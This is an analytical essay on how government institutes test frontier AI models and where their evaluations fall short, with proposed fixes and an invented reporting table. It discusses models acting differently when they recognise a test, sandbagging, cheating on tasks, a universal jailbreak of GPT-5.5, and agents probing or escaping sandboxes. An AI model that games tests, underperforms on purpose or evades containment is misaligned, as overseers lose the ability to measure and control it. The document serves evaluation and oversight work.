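In QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, refusals of harmful requests also fell, even in responses that would not have mentioned a test. The loss of remarks about being tested explained only 4–10% of the fall, while about half came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusal. Unstated awareness of being tested might explain some of the rest.

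The result makes it harder to conclude that a model behaved well because it was being tested, since the intervention may have damaged its ability to refuse. It doesn't show that awareness of being tested is harmless. QwQ-32B is also much weaker than the models that governments worry about most, which may be better at changing their behavior when a prompt looks like a test.

If a model can tell that it is being tested, the effect on the results depends on the kind of test. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown it can do so, whether or not it knew the network was simulated. A low score is less conclusive, because the model could have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. In tests of behaviour, a model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing is real, so UK AISI's figures for GPT-6 Astra's unrequested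 attacks could be too low or too high.

China's registration test may be especially easy for models to recognise as a test, because companies build it from banks of questions on listed risks. Li and colleagues found that three leading models identified a group of standard benchmarks as tests more than 83% of the time on average.

### The released product may differ from the tested one

Developers often keep changing a product's safeguards until release. In April 2026 UK AISI tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute could not check whether the final version worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

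OpenAI says it fixed the problem, and that its own campaigns with outside testers confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. The company also reserved the more dangerous cyber functions for vetted users. Transformer points out that OpenAI can monitor requests and ban accounts, which could stop an attacker even after a successful jailbreak.

OpenAI may well be right that the released version blocks every verified jailbreak, but that is a weaker achievement than withstanding a new search by experts. UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by the end of 2025. Its result for GPT-5.5 therefore shows that an earlier version could be jailbroken, but how well the released version would resist a new search is unknown. The hacking scores are less affected, because changing the filters doesn't alter what the model can do without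 them.

Short testing periods make this problem more likely. SecureBio, a private non-profit that tests models' biology skills, had agreed on five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A voluntary standard for evaluators says that at least 20 are often necessary. Government institutes that test under voluntary agreements also depend on the developer's schedule. If a developer finishes its fixes the day before launch, even a well-funded institute can't repeat six hours of attacks and analyse the results in time.

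Testing the released product would show whether the fix worked, but people would already be using it by then. The result would also apply only until the developer next updated its filters.

### Simulated tasks may not predict real use

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said the problem grows as testers move from a single model to a complete product and then to several agents working together, because each step adds sources of variation.

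UK AISI's cyber ranges have no human defenders, so their pass rates don't measure how often a model would succeed against a company with security staff. Question sets are even less like real use, because a person who wants to misuse a model's answers still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work.

A test that finds no failures is especially hard to generalize from. If a tester runs a model 300 times independently and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, a product with a million similar sessions would produce about 10,000 failures. This calculation assumes that the test resembles those sessions, and running the same test more times would not establish that.

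Testers may also miss a serious mistake if they check only the final result of an AI agent's work. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that there is no standard way to test how safely agents act, even when they book a flight.

The results are still useful despite these limits. Conrad Stosz of the research non-profit Transluce told NPR that they are among the best evidence available on the safety of AI models. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks to pursue long-term goals beyond those tasks. AI agents attacked Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, so at least some of the hacking skill seen in simulations carries over to real systems.

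Another response is to base tests on real conversations. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes work by OpenAI in which a new model writes the next turn of a recorded conversation. These replies can often predict how the model would behave in a full simulation, even with fairly messy public data. This method takes fewer resources than building an environment, and the tasks come from real users.

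But a recorded conversation still contains text written by an older model. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of real conversations, the original model still influenced how test-like the conversations seemed. Government testers also have few such records of their own, while developers have millions. And ordinary conversations would not help much in testing for dangers that almost never come up in them.

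### Results may stay secret

The American testing centre has published little since early summer 2026, though reports differ about when it stopped. The first sign came in May, when the Commerce Department removed its announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Reuters' *US Commerce Dept. Quietly Deletes AI Security Testing Deal*.

In June, about a week after President Trump's order on voluntary testing, officials told the centre, then called CAISI, to stop publishing model assessments while the government put the order into effect. Internal testing continued. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, reports the instruction, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter.

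Yet CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and its joint assessment with UK AISI of Kimi K3 on 23 July. Neither document explains the apparent exception. Both models are Chinese, and Trump's AI Action Plan specifically directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models publicly, so the June instruction may have applied only to American ones. Or officials may have approved these two reports individually.

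The White House completed its testing framework by 1 August and arranged to brief companies a few days later, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. If the ban on publication was meant to last only until then, new reports should have followed, but none seems to have appeared. The Associated Press writes that Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, which fits a halt in June with two exceptions in July.

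The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News (2026) reported on it. That month the administration reached an agreement with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. The administration later declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In November the centre, by then called CAISSI, still wasn't publishing its research, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. There was no sign of change by early December.

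#### The case for secrecy

Governments have good reasons to keep some of this information private. A detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help attackers choose tools or copy a successful method. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, an opinion column, argues that early testing gives the government a head start on new offensive and defensive capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. It also argues that the science is too immature for any test to certify a model as safe, so the public may be missing less information than it thinks.

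Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that details useful to attackers should stay classified, but objects to hiding the evaluation criteria and the definition of a covered model. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether a company got approval because of the evidence or its political connections. They may have the same doubt when the government blocks a model.

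The objection seems stronger than the case for keeping everything secret. Publishing a definition of which models qualify wouldn't help anyone break into a network, and UK AISI publishes success rates, token budgets and the general design of its tests while keeping the tasks private. Publishing even a success rate carries some risk, because criminals could use it to choose a model, but they can also get that information from developers' advertisements and public benchmarks.

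#### What Britain and China publish

UK AISI names the models it tests and publishes results that their developers would probably prefer to keep private. Its results let The Decoder, for example, report cheating rates for five named models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute has also published an account of its own containment failure. But it doesn't publish everything, and some findings appear first, or only, in a developer's system card.

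Chinese bodies reveal less about individual models. CAICT, the state research institute, has published overall results and risk levels but left most models anonymous. Its 2026 programme covers companies that sign up for it, according to ChinAI. Companies that expect to do badly may stay away, so the published results could make the industry look better than it is.

Individual services' scores on the registration test don't appear to be public, so a customer can't tell whether a registered chatbot passed easily or barely.

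### Results may not affect the decision

A government can also test a model but decide whether to restrict or approve it on other grounds. According to Transformer, CAISI had only a peripheral role when the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and when it delayed and then approved GPT-5.6. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and CAISI's head was reportedly briefed on the model's technical capabilities. But the outcome apparently depended more on a struggle among senior officials, presidential advisers and business leaders.

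Influence is hard to measure from outside, because a confidential briefing could affect a decision without leaving a public trace. Transformer also mentions reports that CAISI would have a crucial role in the new voluntary standards. Still, the published scores can't explain these decisions, and nobody outside the government can check how much the unpublished scores affected them.

UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its jailbreak of GPT-5.5 led OpenAI to change the model's safeguards, but the institute had no power to delay the release until it had checked the changes.

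## Which changes of method should later evaluations adopt?

Several of the most useful changes would cost little. Testers already have refusal counts, results at smaller token budgets and a score for each task, and only need to publish them. New private tasks, repeat tests by a second institute and trials with people cost much more, so testers will have to choose the cases where these are most needed.

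Official guidance covers some of these changes. In January 2026 CAISI released NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks, which are tests that software scores without a person judging each answer. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results.

In February the International Network listed the practices its members agree on and the questions they consider open. According to UK AISI, the first point of agreement is that an evaluation needs a clear objective. The list reflects much of CAISI's work, including the January draft, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

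The most detailed advice is in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It mainly covers capability tests. It covers agents only partly and leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of how models tend to behave, and trials with people. International guidance is therefore most limited for some of the tests that matter most to governments.

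UK AISI published guidance on 12 October 2026 for the companies that build leading models. In its summary, the institute says the guidance covers the technical practices those companies most urgently need. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, says it addresses gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate models.

### Commit to the tests in advance

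A tester who sees the results first can pick benchmarks that support a particular conclusion, perhaps without meaning to. Across CAISI's nine benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored an average of 4.8 points below Opus 4.6. On only the five benchmarks most favorable to DeepSeek, it would have scored 1.8 points higher than Opus 4.6.

The usual remedy is preregistration. The Network considers it best practice and defines it as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments and a draft of the report before the tester starts setting up the model. CAISI says it chose the test suite for its DeepSeek evaluation in advance, but outsiders can't check this.

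CAISI could post its plan before each test. If the plan has to stay secret, CAISI could instead post a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the plan's file. The hash doesn't reveal the contents, but it would no longer match if anyone edited the file.

The drawback of preregistration is that testers often find a broken task or think of a better test halfway through. They can still make changes if they list them and also report the result of the original plan. The Network gives no figures on how much preregistration improves AI evaluations, so the case for it rests mainly on its wide use in other fields.

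### Keep tasks private and replace them as they age

Keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk that models have trained on them, and the Network recommends considering that risk when choosing a benchmark. CAISI already keeps them private in PortBench and its security tests. Its scores are only suggestive evidence that this helps, because PortBench is also harder than the public software benchmark. NIST uses unseen data in its AI Technology Evaluation, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* says this should give more rigorous results than public benchmarks.

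Private tasks don't stay useful forever. Testing a model on someone else's servers requires sending it the questions, which the host could keep. Models also improve until the tasks are too easy, as happened almost immediately with Zero Energy.

DualChem is a recent example of a government sharing this work with a company. CAISI's predecessor and Scale AI announced their partnership in February 2025, and the government chose chemistry as the subject. Experts selected the 600 questions, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions are ambiguous rather than openly harmful. One example is how to synthesise a protein, where the same process could make something useful or dangerous.

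FedScoop reports that the roughly 30 models still answered in most cases where they identified a possible harmful use for a question. The researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

Scale also wanted to know how much a novice could gain from a model. Accuracy alone can't measure this, because a novice might not understand a correct answer or might have found it online anyway. Another weakness of the arrangement is that Scale also does testing work for private clients, so CAISSI needs to know who at the company can see the questions.

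### Repeat the runs and publish results for each task

A single run can be misleading. The Network explains that even with the temperature set to zero, answers can vary because of how a provider groups requests for processing. It recommends attempting each task several times, calculating beforehand how many tasks the test needs, and giving a margin of error with the result.

Five attempts per task were about enough in the third joint exercise, but a cyber range with one long task needs more. Repeating such a test isn't necessarily expensive. At the median cost on Zero Energy, 12 runs of GPT-6 Astra would cost about $5,100 and 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra about $2,000. Time is a bigger problem, since GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, but testers can run attempts in parallel if they have enough computers.

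UK AISI has also released optstop, a tool that makes more attempts where uncertainty is high and stops where an estimate is precise or stable enough. The stopping rule matters because it can bias the reported pass rate. Suppose a model succeeds half the time, and a tester stops after one attempt if it succeeds but otherwise tries once more. The tester will report 100% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 0% a quarter of the time, for an average of 62.5%. Setting a rule in advance that depends on precision largely avoids this bias.

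The Network tells testers to keep full logs of the model's work and of any AI grader's decisions, along with the model version, the provider and all the settings. Testers could also publish one line of data per attempt, with a code number in place of the task's text. Outsiders could then check the margins of error themselves and find out, for example, whether CAISI treated the stages of each ExploitBench attack as independent.

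### Count refusals, faults and cheating separately

METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated cheating. Readers can judge how much such choices affect the results if they know how many attempts involved cheating, refusals or broken software.

CAISI and UK AISI already publish cheating rates. The Network recommends sorting failures into consistent categories and using AI models to scan transcripts when there are too many for people to read. It also recommends that testers compare the scanner's verdicts with human ones.

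When cheating is rare, most of the transcripts a scanner flags can be honest, and people still have to read them. Suppose a model cheats in 30 of 10,000 attempts. A scanner catches 27 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the honest attempts, which is about 100. People then have to read about 127 transcripts to confirm 27 cases.

Estimating how many cases the scanner missed is even harder. If people read 300 of the unflagged transcripts and find no cheating, the true rate among all unflagged transcripts could still be about 1%, or roughly 100 missed cases, although in this example there are only three. Testers should therefore report how many unflagged transcripts they read.

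### Give scores at several token budgets

The results on The Last Ones show that a score at one computing budget is a poor guide to what an attacker with more money or patience could do. UK AISI makes this argument in its work on such budgets, and it has published hacking results at both 2.5 million and 50 million tokens.

Scores for smaller budgets can require almost no extra testing, because testers can calculate them from the records of runs at the largest budget, as the institutes did in the third joint exercise. This works less well if the software shows the model its limit, because the model might work differently under a lower one.

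Larger budgets also make a test suite too easy sooner. Help Net Security reports that this left UK AISI unable to estimate time horizons reliably. Keeping one low budget for comparisons over time and adding a high one to measure current ability would deal with both problems, at least until models solve every task at the low budget too.

### Have a second institute repeat part of the test

The best evidence for this change is the 2024 pilot, in which the institutes compared their code and found the software problems behind Singapore's low mathematics score. Singapore might never have noticed them if it had worked alone.

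A second institute can check an evaluation by repeating only some of its tasks. If each institute makes one attempt at the same 50 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores could be as much as 10 percentage points. A comparison of that size can reveal a badly broken set-up but not a difference of two or three points.

Shared software makes evaluations easier to repeat. The Network recommends established packages such as Inspect and Moonshot. In June 2026 UK AISI published an engineering playbook, with some of its code, which it says other organisations can use as a model for their own testing platforms.

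Access is harder to arrange. According to a Politico report that Kelly summarises, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 not to share new models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. The Indian Express reports that the institute has since gained access to some of the latest models. Another such request could still delay a second test until after release. Access to open-weight models is easier because any institute can download them.

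### Match the safeguards, then test the released version

CAISI's unfiltered capability scores don't measure how much help an ordinary customer would get. The Network asks testers to state whether safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice. A better comparison would test each model twice, once with as few safeguards as possible, to measure its ability, and once as the public gets it. For an open-weight model, the first test should use a version with its trained refusals removed, because a criminal could remove them too.

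This roughly doubles the number of runs. It also requires developers to supply versions without safeguards, which are dangerous if they leak.

The second of these tests should use the released product. After a late fix like the one to GPT-5.5's safeguards, repeating the old attack is quick but only shows whether the company fixed that weakness. Searching for new attacks can reveal other weaknesses but can take hours of expert work. Developers could allow time for this search by freezing the product's configuration for a few days before launch.

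Such retests don't seem to be routine anywhere, although the GAO tested products already on sale. Singapore's institute has written advice on testing the whole AI system that people use instead of the model alone. According to UK AISI, the advice recommends realistic test environments and a mix of rule-based, AI and human marking.

### Compare models with people

A model's score of 10% could be excellent or terrible, depending on how well people do on the same test. The Network says human baselines are useful for this reason, but that they also need to be statistically sound. UK AISI already has human baselines for some of its hacking, biology and chemistry tests.

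Testers also need to describe the people they compare models with. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government press release, says models now outperform "PhD-level researchers" on scientific knowledge tests. That phrase suggests laboratory scientists, but UK AISI's comparison group was broader.

A baseline shows whether a model beats a person, but testers need an uplift trial to measure how much better people do with the model than without it. CAISSI opened a draft on such trials for comment on 24 November 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), in which SI stands for "super intelligence", gives 22 February as the deadline, so the advice may still change.

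A sound trial assigns people at random to work with or without the model. Both groups should get equal time and the same internet access, and the graders shouldn't know who had the model. The testers should decide beforehand what counts as success, such as a feasible written plan or finished laboratory work.

The number of people needed depends on how often each group succeeds. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number in each group is approximately:

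n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² / (q − p)²

Here p is the success rate without the model, q is the rate with it, and m is the average of the two. If the model raises success from 20% to 40%, the trial needs about 80 people in each group. If it raises success from 5% to 10%, the trial needs about 435 in each group. Success is likely to be rarest on the most difficult and dangerous tasks, so those need the largest trials.

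Such trials are also slow, and newer models may come out before the results do. They can't use real weapons, so researchers have to find harmless tasks that need similar skills. Governments should probably save trials for the few questions on which a decision depends, and use question sets to decide which models to test this way.

### Contain the test

The Network advises testers to switch off internet access unless a test needs it and to isolate the environment carefully. In the UK AISI test that went wrong in July 2026, a local copy of the necessary tools would have been enough, though using local copies would make some tests less realistic.

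Isolation can fail, so someone also has to monitor evaluations as they run. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called for strong safeguards and real-time oversight after the incidents, and warned that detecting a problem afterwards would not be enough.

Three American agencies have since issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and evaluation. They include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, and confirming that the agents are contained before they resume work, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. It is too early to know whether the practices reduce incidents.

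Testers should also check the containment itself. In an experiment that UK AISI described in April 2026, an agent in a closed environment identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of the institute's research history, despite countermeasures. The institute has also built SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of such environments. A new model's score on it could help testers decide how much isolation the other tests need.

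### Where the proposals conflict

**Secrecy and replication.** Outsiders can't repeat a test without the tasks, but developers can train on tasks that become public. A reasonable compromise is to share the tasks with a second government institute while they are in use and publish them once they are retired, except for any that would help an attacker. NIST is also looking for technical solutions. In March 2026 it announced a research collaboration that aims to meet the requirements of developers and data owners while keeping evaluations rigorous.

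A suite has to stay the same for scores to be comparable over time, but an old suite becomes saturated, which means the best models all score near the top and it can't separate them. Testers can replace some of the tasks each year, keep the rest, and run a few older models on the new tasks to link the two sets of scores. They should decide in advance when a task is due for replacement. Otherwise, they could drop a benchmark because they dislike the result and claim it was saturated.

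The 2024 pilot showed that a better prompt can add several points to a score, so a comparison is unfair if testers put more work into one model's prompts than into another's. But a shared prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. The Network's solution is to mark all answers the same way but let prompts and settings differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do.

Testers could report two scores for each model, one with a common set-up and one after tuning, and give every model the same number of tuning runs. The Network warns that tuning on the tasks used for the final score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and says testers must not do it. As a starting point, it suggests setting aside a few tasks for exploration, using 70–80% for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final test.

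That protection makes the measured pass rate less precise. With 200 tasks, a tester might use 4 for exploration, 150 for tuning and 46 for the final test. For a pass rate of 50%, the standard error would be 7.4 percentage points, compared with 3.5 if all 200 tasks counted. UK AISI's expert tier probably had 21 tasks in spring 2026, so the same split would leave only about five for the final test. The Network says its percentages are only a rule of thumb. For a suite that small, it would make more sense to tune on easier or public tasks and save all 21 for the final test.

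### A minimum reporting table

The table below gives results for an invented test of one model's hacking skills, with five attempts at each of 60 tasks. Publishing a table like this wouldn't reveal any of the tasks.

The 95% interval for the main result is 39–61% because it allows for differences between tasks. Treating the 300 attempts as independent would give 44–56%, which is too narrow. Leaving out the refusals and broken environments gives a pass rate of 150 out of 276, or 54%. The released product that ordinary customers use, with its filters on, solved the tasks in only 4% of attempts.

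| Item | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Question | Can the model exploit flaws in poorly defended software without human help? |
| Plan | Posted on 2 March, before testing; 2 of the 62 planned tasks dropped because nobody could solve them |
| Tasks | 60 private tasks: 40 from last year's suite and 20 new |
| Model | Pre-release version of 9 March |
| Agent | Same simple agent for every model, with ten tuning runs each on 20 separate tasks |
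| Safeguards in the main test | Filters off, trained refusals on |
| Main result, 50 million tokens | 150 of 300 attempts (50%, 95% interval 39–61%) |
| Smaller budgets | 39% with 10 million tokens, 24% with 2.5 million |
| Consistency | 39 tasks solved at least once (65%), 21 solved every time (35%) |
| Other attempts | 90 wrong or incomplete, 30 out of tokens, 15 refusals, 9 broken environments, 6 cases of cheating |
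| Human checks | All 156 apparent successes and 50 of the failures |
| Evaluation awareness | Model mentioned a possible test in 36 attempts (12%) |
| Second institute | 36 of 75 attempts on 15 of the tasks, compared with 39 of 75 in the first test |
| Released version, filters on | 12 of 300 attempts (4%), two days after launch |
| Human baseline | 12 security professionals, two per task, with four hours for each task: 42 of 120 attempts (35%) |
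| Containment | No internet access, live monitoring, no escape attempts found |
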